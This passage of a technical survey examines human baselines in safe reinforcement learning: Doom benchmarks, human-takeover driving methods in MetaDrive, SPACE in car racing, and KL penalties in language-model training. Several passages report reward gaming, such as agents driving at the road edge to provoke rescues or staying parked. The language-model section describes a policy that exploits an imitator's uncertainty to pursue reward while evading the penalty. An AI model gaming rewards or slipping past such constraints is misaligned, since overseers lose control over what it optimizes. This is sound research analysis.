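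The agent has an advantage in reaction time. Doom runs in real time at 35 steps a second, and a person needs roughly a quarter of a second to respond to something on the screen, or about nine steps. The agent can choose a precise action for each image it receives. This may explain why Collateral Damage, where the player fires rockets at moving enemies with neutral characters nearby, is the only task in which Tomilin and colleagues consider PPOPID comparable to the human.

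People are also better at recognizing what is on the screen, but this seems to account for only a small part of the gap. When Tomilin and colleagues gave PPOPID images of Level 2 Armament Burden in which each type of object had its own flat color, its reward rose by 21%. The human's reward on the same task was 16.85, about three times PPOPID's usual 5.50.

The human averages also have no measure of spread. Suppose the player's cost in Remedy Rush varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of a ten-episode average would then be $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$, so a player whose true average was 5 could easily record 5.65. By the same reasoning, the 4.99 in Level 3 Collateral Damage is weak evidence that the player's true average was under 5. The large differences in Armament Burden are much less likely to be due to chance, but a different player might have been more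 careful or shot less accurately.

### Strategies the agents missed

Tomilin and colleagues attribute many of the human's higher scores on the harder levels to strategy rather than precise control. In Armament Burden, a player can discard all the weapons it is carrying, and the human did this to get rid of very heavy ones far from the delivery zone. Because discarding brings no immediate reward, the agents never learned to do it and avoided heavy weapons altogether. On Level 3, the agents also kept picking up the worthless items.

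In Remedy Rush, the map goes dark at intervals on Levels 2 and 3, and a player who finds a pair of night-vision goggles can see permanently. Fetching the goggles first is the better strategy, but none of the algorithms learned to do this consistently. In Level 3 of Detonator's Dilemma, a player can push the explosive barrels away from bystanders before setting them off. The agents mostly kept away from the barrels, because detonating one at close range harms the agent and incurs cost.

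In each case the useful action brings a benefit only later, so an agent learning by trial and error has to complete the whole sequence by chance before it can learn that the first step helped. The total cost does not show whether the agent has learned this. An agent that leaves the barrels alone can have a similar cost to a person who moves them, though only the person has found a way to do the job safely.

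The algorithms can learn at least one of these strategies. Tomilin and colleagues trained one PPOPID agent on Remedy Rush for 100 million steps at each level in turn, and another for all 300 million steps on Level 3. The first agent learned to look for the goggles on the easier levels and kept doing so on Level 3. Its reward there was 18.82, against 6.65 for the other agent, and its cost of 4.90 was within the budget. The human's reward of 36.91 was still almost twice as high.

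It is unclear whether a later agent has beaten the human scores, and the HASARD software package's page lists no leaderboard. The gaps reported here are between one player and the algorithms that Tomilin and colleagues tested for their 2025 paper, and newer methods may have narrowed them.

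## Human drivers who supervise and demonstrate: MetaDrive

The human player in HASARD only set a score, but in a series of experiments with MetaDrive, a driving simulator, people also teach the agent. They watch it drive as it learns and take the controls when it does something wrong. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, the method that the later work builds on.

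### The driving task

The agent drives a car to a destination past other vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles. It receives a list of numbers instead of a picture, including its speed, heading, distance from the road's edges and 240 distance readings of its surroundings. It sets the steering and the acceleration or braking ten times a second. Li and colleagues trained agents in 50 scenes and tested them in 50 others.

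The agent earns reward for progress toward the destination and for speed, plus 20 points on arrival. Each collision with a vehicle or obstacle adds 1 to the cost.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give a more exact formula. Apart from terms for collisions and for the end of the episode, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = (d_t - d_{t-1}) + 0.1\,\frac{v_t}{v_{\max}},$$

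where $d_t$ is the car's position along the route in meters, $v_t$ is its speed and $v_{\max}$ is the highest speed the road allows. Their description differs from the earlier one in two details. The arrival bonus is 10 instead of 20, and a collision adds 1 to the cost at every time step, so a long scrape costs more than a brief knock. Both papers report identical scores for several algorithms, down to the decimals, so the reward was probably the same and one of the two figures for the bonus is a mistake.

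### How a person takes over

The supervisor in HACO sits at a steering wheel with pedals and watches the car on a screen. Each time step works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state and proposes an action, $a_n$.
2. The person decides whether to step in. To take over, they press a paddle beside the wheel and drive the car themselves.
3. The simulator carries out the person's action, $a_h$, if they have taken over, and otherwise the agent's.
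4. The software records the step. During a takeover, it saves both the person's action and the one the agent proposed.

Li and colleagues call the steps recorded during a takeover a partial demonstration. It covers only situations that the agent's own driving led to and in which the person thought the agent needed help. It also pairs each action worth copying with the agent's action that the person rejected. HACO uses these pairs to train a value function, which estimates how good each action is, to give the person's action a higher value than the agent's. HACO uses neither the reward nor the collision cost.

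The value function alone would teach the agent to provoke takeovers. When Li and colleagues trained a version with no charge for them, the agent drove straight at the edge of the road, where the person had always rescued it, and never reached a destination in the tests. HACO therefore adds an intervention cost, a training penalty for making the supervisor take over. It applies only at the first step of a takeover, because the action at that step is the one that made the person step in:

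$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n \rVert\,\lVert a_h \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two actions. Each action is an arrow with a steering part and an acceleration part, and the similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When the agent accelerates straight ahead, the intervention cost is 2 if the person brakes and 1 if the person turns the wheel without accelerating or braking. The cost is 0 if the person also accelerates straight ahead but half as hard, because the formula ignores the arrows' lengths.

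The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\right],$$

where $Q$ is the value learned from the pairs, $\mathcal{H}$ is a bonus for trying varied actions, and $Q^{\text{int}}$ is the intervention cost that the agent can expect from now on.

A flat penalty of 1 per takeover, though simpler, can punish the agent for correcting its own mistake, because people react late and the agent may already be making the correction when the person presses the paddle. In the one run that Li and colleagues tried with a flat penalty, the agent learned to stay at the starting point. Its collision cost was 0.42 per episode, lower than the normal HACO agent's 0.79, but it completed no trips.

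Intervention cost and collision cost can move in opposite directions. A takeover that prevents a crash usually adds intervention cost but no collision cost, while a crash the supervisor fails to prevent usually adds collision cost but no intervention cost. A person may also take over because the car is waiting too long at an empty junction, which endangers nobody. A falling intervention cost therefore shows that the agent is acting more like its supervisor, which is evidence of safety only if the supervisor is careful and attentive.

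### The scores

These are some of the test results that Li and colleagues report, with the number of collisions during training:

| Driver | Return | Cost | Success | Training collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 358.19 ± 86.00 | 0.16 ± 0.61 | 98% | – |
| HACO | 349.25 ± 11.45 | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 83% | 30 |
| SAC, reward shaping | 386.77 ± 35.1 | 0.73 ± 1.18 | 82% | 2,768 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 351.96 ± 101.88 | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 73% | 1,840 |
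| Behavior cloning | 101.63 ± 16.06 | 1.00 ± 0.45 | 1% | – |

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With reward shaping, it trains on the reward minus the collision cost. SAC-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty during training to meet a cost limit of 1.

The human has a higher return and a lower cost than HACO. So does SAC with reward shaping on these averages, though the difference in cost is tiny. HACO's advantage is in training, where it needed 30,000 steps instead of a million and had about 1% as many collisions.

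SAC with reward shaping earned 28.58 more points than the human but had 0.57 more collisions per episode, so it ranks higher unless each collision is penalized by more than about 50 points, roughly the reward for driving 50 meters. SAC would rank first and the human second under a cost limit of 1, but the human would be the only entry in the table to meet a limit of 0.5.

### More reward and more collisions

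SAC collided more than four times as often as the human and still had a higher return, partly because collisions barely affect the return. Reward shaping subtracts only 1 point per collision, while a typical episode is worth more than 350. Several algorithms averaged more than one collision per episode, so collisions don't end the episode either.

This explains why SAC's collisions didn't lower its return much, but not why it earned 29 points more than the human. Faster driving seems the obvious answer, but the formula rules it out. At ten steps a second, a car moving at $v_t$ meters per second covers $0.1\,v_t$ meters per step, so over a whole trip

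$$\sum_t 0.1\,\frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} = \frac{\text{distance driven}}{v_{\max}}.$$

The speed reward for a completed trip is therefore the same at any speed. A driver who reaches the destination earns nearly all the points available on that route. The human reached it on 98% of trips and SAC on 82%. If the formula applied in 2022, SAC could hardly have averaged 29 points more than the human on the same routes, so either the routes differed or chance played a large part.

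### Where the human figures come from

The human drivers and the policies probably drove different routes. Li and colleagues describe a dataset of one hour of human driving, about 36,000 steps, which they recorded in the training scenes. Its success rate of 98% and cost of 0.16 exactly match the human figures in the table, so the human scores almost certainly come from the training scenes, while the policies' scores come from the test scenes.

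A licensed driver probably gains little from having seen a simulated road before. Route length matters more, because the return is roughly the number of meters driven. If the test routes were 8% longer on average, that alone would account for SAC's lead. Li and colleagues could settle this by having the person drive the 50 test scenes. They also call the recordings "high-quality demonstrations" without saying whether they left out any poor ones.

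The human scores Peng and colleagues report in the follow-up seem to have the same origin. They list 39 collisions in 30,000 steps of human driving and an average of 0.39 per episode, which implies 100 episodes of about 30 seconds each. The scores therefore appear to describe the demonstrations used to train the imitation methods rather than a separate test drive.

The ± figures also measure different things. Li and colleagues define them as standard deviations across training runs, three for HACO and five for SAC. A person has no training runs, so the human driver's ±86.00 is presumably the variation between episodes. Single episodes naturally vary much more than averages of many episodes.

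A rough calculation of standard errors puts them on the same scale. If the hour of driving contained 120 episodes, the standard error of the human's average is $86/\sqrt{120} \approx 8$ points for return and $0.61/\sqrt{120} \approx 0.06$ for cost. HACO's standard errors are about 7 points and 0.18. The 9-point difference between the human's and HACO's returns could easily be chance, but the difference of 0.63 in cost is much too large to be chance. SAC's lead of 29 points over the human is about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

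SAC's average cost of 0.73 ± 1.18 may also differ from the cost of a typical run. Four runs with a cost of 0.2 and a fifth with 2.8 would give roughly that average and spread, and most SAC agents would then be nearly as safe as the human.

One person took part in each HACO experiment, so the results don't show how much the scores would change with another driver or supervisor.

### A good driver and a poor clone

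The human succeeded on 98% of trips, but a behavior cloning policy trained on the same hour of driving succeeded on 1%. A clone can predict the human's actions well and still fail this often, because a trip has hundreds of steps and a single unrecoverable mistake is enough to fail it. If the clone makes such a mistake at 1.5% of steps, its chance of completing a 300-step trip is $0.985^{300} \approx 1\%$. The clone also has few examples of recovery to learn from, because a skilled driver rarely makes mistakes.

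Takeovers supply the missing examples, but they are biased toward slow driving because supervisors usually rescue the car by slowing it down. Li and colleagues report that HACO agents consequently drive slowly and often yield at intersections. A slow trip receives the same return as a fast one, so the return doesn't reflect this slowness.

### Whose collisions count in training

HACO's 30 training collisions resulted from the combined behavior of the agent and the supervisor. The supervisor was driving in 8,316 of the 30,000 steps (28%) and could have caused some of the collisions. Others happened because the supervisor took over too late or not at all.

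Peng and colleagues derive a limit on how often such a pair goes wrong. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the person acts wrongly while driving, $\kappa$ the chance that the agent acts wrongly and the person lets it happen, and $\psi$ the share of steps in which the person drives. The chance of a wrong action at any step is then at most

$$\kappa + \epsilon\psi.$$

With an alert supervisor, $\kappa$ can be small even if the agent drives badly. A low number of training collisions is therefore evidence of good supervision, but doesn't show that the agent can drive safely alone. At 300 steps per episode, HACO's training collisions average about 0.3 per episode, compared with 0.16 for the human alone and 0.79 for the trained agent alone.

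In follow-up experiments, Peng and colleagues trained agents with three input devices. The safest training did not produce the safest agent. With a steering wheel, there were 12 collisions during training, and the finished agent had 1.54 per episode in tests. With a keyboard, there were 76 during training but 0.90 per episode in tests. These comparisons rest on very few runs.

### Later methods

Peng and colleagues' method, proxy value propagation (PVP), learns from takeovers without a separate intervention cost. At each takeover step, it trains the value function toward +1 for the person's action and −1 for the agent's. It also trains each step's value toward 0.99 times the best value at the next step, which carries these values back to earlier steps. An action that leads to a value of 1 ten steps later gets a value of about $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. This lets PVP learn from stretches where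 the agent drove and nobody intervened.

When the human used a keyboard, the PVP agent had a return of 353.64, a cost of 0.90 and a success rate of 86%, compared with 347.52, 0.39 and 97% for the human. The agent's return was again slightly higher, but it collided more than twice as often.

The PVP score also has an advantage over the human average because Peng and colleagues tested saved versions of the agent from different points in training and reported the best one. If 20 versions all had a true success rate of 80%, and each drove 50 test trips, the highest score would be about 90% on average.

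When Peng and colleagues trained HACO again for comparison, its success rate was 14% with a keyboard and 36% with a steering wheel, far below the original 83%. They used different supervision sessions and training settings, such as batches of 128 steps instead of 1,024. It is unclear which change mattered most, but the original result evidently depends on more than the method.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, show the supervisor where the car is heading. Once a second, their software predicts the next ten steps, assuming the agent repeats its current action, and draws the path as a row of dots. If the dots run into another car, the person can take over before the car is in danger. Training then treats the person's correction as better than the agent's action at the current position and at the next four predicted ones. The correction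 is less likely to be right further ahead, and a horizon of four steps worked best in their tests.

With human supervisors, this method reached a success rate of 76% after 10,000 steps, while PVP reached 46%. Behavior cloning, trained on 20,000 steps of human driving, had a success rate of 0%, compared with 95% for the human.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, applied the approach to physical robots. They added behavior cloning to PVP and trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot to follow a person. They also trained the delivery robot to drive along a corridor with obstacles. Each training session lasted 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. The robots then succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on the task, and usually did better than behavior-cloned policies trained on the same amount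 of human data. Each task had only 20 trials, so even a perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. There is no human score for these tasks.

### Stand-in experts

Many of these experiments involve no human. In the simulated part of the mobile-robot study, a program trained for 20 million steps acts as the supervisor. It takes over whenever it would have given the agent's action a probability below 0.05. The program reaches its destination in about 80% of episodes, and about 10% of episodes end in a collision.

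Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, use only stand-ins. In their method, called AIM, the agent learns to predict when the expert would disagree with it, and asks for help at those moments. The table compares the results with those of the methods that had human supervisors:

| Method | Expert | Expert's return | Expert's success | Agent's return | Agent's success |
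|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | Human | 358.19 | 98% | 349.25 | 83% |
| PVP | Human | 347.52 | 97% | 353.64 | 86% |
| Predictive preference learning | Human | 349.2 | 95% | 324.8 | 76% |
| AIM | Program | 336.5 | 84% | 328.4 | 82% |

The AIM agent comes closest to its expert's success rate, and Cai and colleagues call the result near-optimal. But that expert is a program that fails on 16% of trips, while the people in the other experiments failed on 2% to 5%. An agent that matched the program would fail at least three times as often as those people. The main results for AIM and for predictive preference learning also omit collision cost, so the success rates don't show how many collisions happened along the way.

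Researchers use programs as stand-ins for human supervisors because human sessions take a long time and vary from one to the next. A program can supervise the same experiment five times under identical conditions. Researchers can also see what it would have done at every step, including those where it didn't take over.

A program is probably easier to learn from than a person, because it computes its actions from the same numbers that the learner receives, whereas a person reacts to a screen after a delay. In the AIM experiments, behavior cloning reached a 33% success rate from 2,000 steps of a program's driving, but in the other studies it reached no more than about 7% from 20,000 to 36,000 steps of human driving. Differences in training may explain some of this gap. The results for predictive preference learning are easier to compare, because Cai and colleagues ran it for 10,000 steps with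 each kind of supervisor. The agent reached 81% with the program and needed 1,800 steps of expert driving, compared with 76% and 2,900 steps with a person.

### Human effort as a further cost

Neither the return nor the collision cost includes the time and attention that people spend on supervision. The usual measure is the number of takeover steps. By that measure, HACO needed about 14 minutes of human driving, far less than the hour recorded for behavior cloning. But the supervisor also had to watch the car for the other 36 minutes and be ready to take over at any moment, so the saving in attention was much smaller.

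*HAIM-DRL* reduces takeovers further. After 20,000 training steps, *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports a takeover rate of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for HACO.

Takeovers can also differ in how tiring they are. For the PVP experiments, Peng and colleagues recruited five students with driving licenses, who practiced until they had completed at least ten successful episodes in each environment. Sessions lasted no more than an hour and were followed by at least three hours of rest. The students later rated each method from 1 (stressful) to 5 (relaxed), and HACO scored 2.3 and PVP 4.7. A HACO agent picks its actions partly at random, which makes the car jitter, and the students found it hard to tell when a sudden swerve needed correcting.

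Cai and colleagues count every step at which the expert has to watch the AIM agent. Under PVP the expert watches all the time, so a budget of 2,000 such steps allows only 2,000 steps of training. An AIM agent calls the expert only when it needs help, and the same budget allowed 7,700 steps. This count assumes the expert doesn't have to watch between calls. That is reasonable when the expert is a program, but a person who has looked away from the screen can't take over a moving car within a tenth of a second. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested AIM with people.

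Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, measure effort and failure in the same unit, the operator's time. Let $c_d$ be the time a person needs to do the task by remote control, $c_f$ the time needed to recover the robot after a failure, and $p_h$ and $p_r$ the chances that the person and the robot succeed. Leaving out an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates, the robot should do the task itself if

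$$(1 - p_r)\,c_f < c_d + (1 - p_h)\,c_f.$$

If a demonstration takes one minute, recovering from a failure takes five, and the person never fails, the robot should work alone once its success rate is above 80%. If the person succeeds only 97% of the time, the threshold falls to 77%. Rigter and colleagues assume in their experiments that the person always succeeds, but the MetaDrive drivers sometimes failed. They also measure a failure only by the time needed to get the robot going again, so for a car the measure would have to include the harm done in a collision.

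## A human policy as the reference to stay near: simulated car racing

The MetaDrive supervisors had to watch the agent throughout training. Recording a person once takes much less human time, and researchers can then fit a reference policy to the recording and keep the learner close to it.

The project page for SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration), *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies*, compares possible reference policies to two driving instructors, an aggressive former race-car driver and a cautious former school-bus driver. SPACE is meant to learn from either while keeping to its own cost limit. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021) describe the method in full in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*. They use "baseline policy" to mean the reference that guides training, not a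 score to beat.

### Measuring the distance between policies

SPACE measures how far the learner's policy $\pi$ is from the reference $\pi_B$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In a state $s$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_B) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_B(a|s)}.$$

If the reference brakes 10% of the time in some state and the learner brakes 50% of the time, the divergence is $0.5\ln 5 + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51$. It is zero if the two policies agree and infinite if the learner sometimes takes an action the reference never takes.

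SPACE adds up the divergence over each episode and keeps the average total, $J_D(\pi)$, below a permitted distance $h$. The learner can therefore depart a long way from the human in one bend if it stays close elsewhere. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a more recent method for robots, instead limits the divergence from a human reference policy in every state. It models both policies as bell curves around an average action, so the limit becomes a maximum distance between the two averages. If both curves have the same spread $\sigma$, the divergence is the squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$, and a limit of 0.5 lets the learner's average action differ from the human's by up to one $\sigma$.

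### Three updates

Each round of SPACE starts from the current policy $\pi_k$ and makes three changes:

1. **Improve the reward.** SPACE looks for a policy that earns more reward but differs only slightly from $\pi_k$. This step comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), and its KL limit applies to the learner's own previous policy, not to the human's.
2. **Move toward the reference.** If the result is further from the reference than $h_k$ allows, SPACE replaces it with the nearest policy that is within that distance.
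3. **Meet the cost limit.** If the result exceeds the cost limit $d$, SPACE replaces it with the nearest policy that doesn't.

In symbols, with $A_r$ for the advantage (how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's average action in that state) and $M$ for the distance between two policies,

$$\pi' = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}[A_r(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\right] \le \delta,$$

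$$\pi'' = \arg\min_\pi\, M(\pi, \pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_D(\pi) \le h_k,$$

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_\pi\, M(\pi, \pi'') \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The cost step comes last, so the cost limit should take priority over staying near the human. The software only approximates this priority. To save computing time, Yang and colleagues calculate the second and third corrections separately, both from the result of the first step, and then add them. The sum can violate the cost limit, since moving toward a careless driver may itself add cost. They also acknowledge that the agent still sometimes violates the limit while learning.

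### Loosening the tie to the human

If the human drives carelessly, there may be no policy that is both close to theirs and within the cost limit. SPACE therefore starts with a small permitted distance and increases it whenever the latest policy has a higher cost or a lower reward than the one before:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + v\,\left(J_c(\pi_k) - d\right)^2.$$

In the racing experiment, the cost limit was 5, the permitted distance $h$ started at 5 and the constant $v$ was 10. If the cost rose to 7, $h$ would grow by $10 \times 2^2 = 40$, from 5 to 45. If the reward fell while the cost was exactly 5, $h$ wouldn't grow.

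The permitted distance can grow but never shrink, which suits a reference that helps early and hinders later. In one task with a simulated four-legged robot, the growing distance led to 2.3 times as much reward as a fixed one, but in another task it made no difference. The starting value of $h$ had little effect on average results, though racing rewards varied much more between runs when it started at 1 than at 25.

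*Safety Correction from Baseline* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives the reference a larger role. The reference is a policy trained for reward alone, and a second policy stays as close to it as possible while meeting a safety condition. For example, a robot arm that used to push a cube straight through an obstacle's position learns to push it around the obstacle in a curve. The second policy is not trained directly for reward, so the method works best when a good safe policy needs only a few local changes to the unsafe one. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not find the best safe policy.

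### What the convergence result guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove that SPACE converges in a simplified version of the problem. Within a number of rounds proportional to at most $1/\epsilon^2$, it reaches a policy that satisfies both limits and that no permitted change would improve by more than $\epsilon$, judging by the local slope of the reward. Halving $\epsilon$ may take four times as many rounds.

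Such a policy may be a local optimum, with much better policies elsewhere. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policies tried along the way are safe, or that the permitted distance will grow enough to include the best safe policy.

The proof assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the policy's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that its slope is bounded. It also assumes that the policies within each limit form a convex set of bounded size, where convex means that any blend of two permitted parameter settings is also permitted. Convexity rarely holds for neural networks, and Yang and colleagues consider the assumption of bounded size too strong in practice.

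### Twenty minutes of human driving

In the racing game, the agent sees a 96 by 96 pixel image and chooses whether to steer, accelerate and brake. It earns $1000/281 \approx 3.56$ points for each of the track's 281 tiles it visits and loses 1 point per time step. The cost is the number of times the car brakes, with a limit of 5 per episode. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

Yang and colleagues list the limit on braking as a safety constraint, but its purpose is a smooth ride. A car that slides off the track without braking has a constraint cost of zero. A careful driver may well brake before every sharp bend, so a human can exceed the braking limit without driving dangerously.

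One player drove with the arrow keys for 20 minutes while the software recorded the images, the player's actions and the rewards. The player was told to stay in the lane but didn't know about the limit on braking. Yang and colleagues chose these conditions to test whether SPACE could learn safely from someone who had no reason to obey the constraint.

The reference policy, which Yang and colleagues call the human baseline policy, was a neural network they trained on the recordings of the player's driving. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it can learn from actions that another policy produced. DDPG estimates how much future reward each action brings and adjusts its policy toward the actions with higher estimates.

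This policy earned a reward of only about 5, and Yang and colleagues say it did not solve the task. They give no figures in the text for its cost or for the player's reward or cost, so a reader can't tell whether the player drove badly or DDPG learned badly from good driving. They call the human demonstration "highly sub-optimal", which assumes that the player drove badly.

The score of 5 is also on an unusual scale. Yang and colleagues report discounted reward, in which each step counts for 1% less than the one before, so a tile visited at step 300 is worth about 5% of one visited at the start. The reward therefore mainly reflects the first few hundred steps, while the cost, which is not discounted, covers the whole drive. By their formula, a parked car would score about −100, so a policy that scores 40 is not eight times as good as one that scores 5.

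### SPACE and its rivals

Yang and colleagues compared SPACE with methods that used the same reference differently or not at all. CPO (constrained policy optimization) and PCPO (its projection-based version) are existing algorithms that train under a cost limit. For the racing task, the results were:

| Method | Use of the human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPACE | Stays within a growing distance | Met the limit, with at least 10% more reward than the best of the next three rows |
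| PCPO | None | About three times SPACE's accumulated cost by the time its reward reached 40 |
| CPO and PCPO, fixed bonus | Constant reward for similarity | Failed to improve the reward |
| CPO and PCPO, fading bonus | Shrinking reward for similarity | Improved slowly, with more violations |
| Pre-training | Imitates first, then seeks reward | Same reward as SPACE, but more slowly and with more violations |

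The paper's headline figures, 40% more reward and ten times fewer violations, are averages over several tasks. Only the racing task involved a human, and the gain there was smaller.

SPACE's distance from the reference first fell and then rose, which suggests that the policy used the human data early on and moved away from it later. PCPO is roughly SPACE without a reference, so comparing the two gives the best evidence that the 20 minutes of driving helped. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the person's skill, because any stable reference might have kept the learner from swerving at random. Testing a reference built from a simple rule, such as "follow the road slowly", would help separate the effect of skill from the effect of having a stable reference. Yang and colleagues suggest rule-based references as future work.

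### Can a learner outscore the person it learned from?

Yang and colleagues say that the reference policy cannot outperform the human because it learned without interacting with the game. This doesn't follow, because the recordings contain rewards as well as actions and a learner can combine the best parts of different laps.

Suppose a player drives two laps of a track with two bends. On the first lap they earn 10 points in the first bend and 2 in the second, and on the second lap they earn 4 and 9. They average 12.5 points per lap. A policy that copies the first lap's line through the first bend and the second lap's line through the second would earn 19, if the car leaves the first bend in a position from which the second line is possible. Such a policy can be learned from the recorded laps alone, given a way to tell which actions worked better.

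The research area of safe policy improvement is built on this possibility. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) train policies on a fixed dataset, without access to the environment, and aim to do at least as well as the policy that produced the data. Their method can improve on that policy where the data are plentiful.

A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. A learner that can't try out actions may overestimate one that is rare in the recordings and then take it constantly. Twenty minutes of driving, with images as input, leaves many situations with little or no data, so DDPG may well have done worse than the player. But that would be a result of this experiment, and Yang and colleagues would need to report the player's score to show it.

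### Two meanings of "safe"

In safe policy improvement, "safe" refers to the return. A policy $\pi$ is safe if it is very likely to earn at least as much as the reference, apart from a small tolerance $\zeta$:

$$\Pr\left(J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_B) - \zeta\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error, such as 5%. In a CMDP, by contrast, a policy is safe if it meets the cost limit, $J_c(\pi) \le d$.

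Suppose that a racing driver averages a return of 100 and brakes 8 times per episode, under a limit of 5. A policy with a return of 110 that brakes 12 times is safe by the first definition and unsafe by the second. A policy with a return of 80 that brakes 3 times is the reverse. (This assumes enough data to know the averages, and a tolerance below 20.)

The first definition makes sense when the existing policy is acceptable and the main danger is replacing it with something worse. In medicine, for instance, the existing policy is what doctors do now. The definition protects people from harm only to the extent that harm lowers the reward.

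*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose the minimum return, which could be the return of the current policy. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to find one promising candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm outputs no policy. Testing many candidates on the same episodes could let a bad one pass by luck.

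The test has to estimate the candidate's return from episodes that another policy produced. It gives more weight to episodes that the candidate would have been more likely to produce:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_B(a_t|s_t)}.$$

If the candidate is twice as likely as the reference to take each of ten recorded actions, the episode gets a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A few episodes can therefore dominate the estimate, and long tasks need a lot of data. The formula also requires the probability of each action under the reference policy. When the reference is a human driver, researchers have to estimate these probabilities from the recordings, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

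Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB, avoids these weights. It counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. For rare actions, the new policy copies the reference's probability, and it gives the remaining probability to the frequent action with the highest estimated return. Suppose that in some state the reference brakes 50% of the time, coasts 30% and accelerates 20%, and the data contain few cases of acceleration. The new policy still accelerates 20% of the time, and the other 80% goes to braking or coasting, whichever has the higher estimated return.

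In SPIBB, researchers choose the threshold for "rare". A lower threshold allows more improvement but weakens the guarantee. One formula in the paper gives the number of examples needed to safely trust the data for every action. For a grid of 25 squares with four moves, returns between −1 and 1, a discount of 0.95, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 8 million examples of each move in each square.

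SPIBB also assumes that the reference policy is known, so using a human as the reference raises the same estimation problem. If the recorded driver occasionally takes a reckless action, SPIBB keeps it at its original frequency until there is enough evidence to reject it.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) brings the two definitions closer together by applying the guarantee to each objective separately. With return and cost as the objectives, the new policy should not be worse than the reference on either by more than the tolerance. In the racing example, this rules out the policy that brakes 12 times. It still allows a policy with a return of 110 that brakes 8 times, even though the limit is 5.

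### Staying near human-written answers

Training a language model can involve a similar reference. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote. They then train it further by reinforcement learning for a reward $r$, such as a score for helpfulness, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

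Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models of the time were trained with some penalty of this type, though the reference for those models is a general predictive model.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025), a paper on driving, derives that the best policy under a KL limit gives each action a probability proportional to the reference's probability times an exponential of the action's advantage. The KL penalty leads to the same form. Suppose the reference gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and a harmless one 99% of the time. If the reward for the harmful answer is higher by $4.6\beta$, training multiplies its probability relative to the harmless answer by about 99, and the trained model gives each answer about half the time.

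The trained model can't give an answer that the reference never gives, because the penalty would be infinite. How well the penalty guards against rare answers depends on how much divergence training allows. With a total divergence of 1, an answer with a probability of one in a million under the reference can reach almost one in ten. The penalty also doesn't account for harm, so it discourages unusual answers whether or not they are harmful, and preserves harmful answers that are common in the human-written data.

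Cohen and colleagues identify a further problem, which arises even if the people who wrote the data are completely trustworthy. The reference only imitates those people, so a policy can stay near it without staying near them. Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitation gives it a 1% chance because it lacks the data to rule it out. A trained policy can then take the action 1% of the time with no penalty, because its divergence from the imitation is zero, even though its divergence from the person is infinite. The same problem applies to SPACE, which stays near the DDPG network rather than the player.

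The gap is widest in unfamiliar situations, where a good imitator has to remain unsure what the person would do. Cohen and colleagues prove, for an idealized imitator, that a policy can wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then pursue reward almost without restraint, while its total divergence from the imitator stays modest. More training data helps only very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. In their experiment, the language model Mixtral-8x7B tended to leave some probability on simple behaviors, and reinforcement learning exploited this despite the penalty. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

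As a remedy, they propose a reference policy that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of guessing. This has theoretical guarantees, but the ideal version requires too much computation, and they had no practical approximation to test.

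## Inferring the rules from demonstrations: highway driving

A learner that stays near a human policy picks up the person's habits along with their caution. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is meant to separate the two, so that a learner can follow the same rules as the person without copying their habits.

### A shortcut that nobody takes

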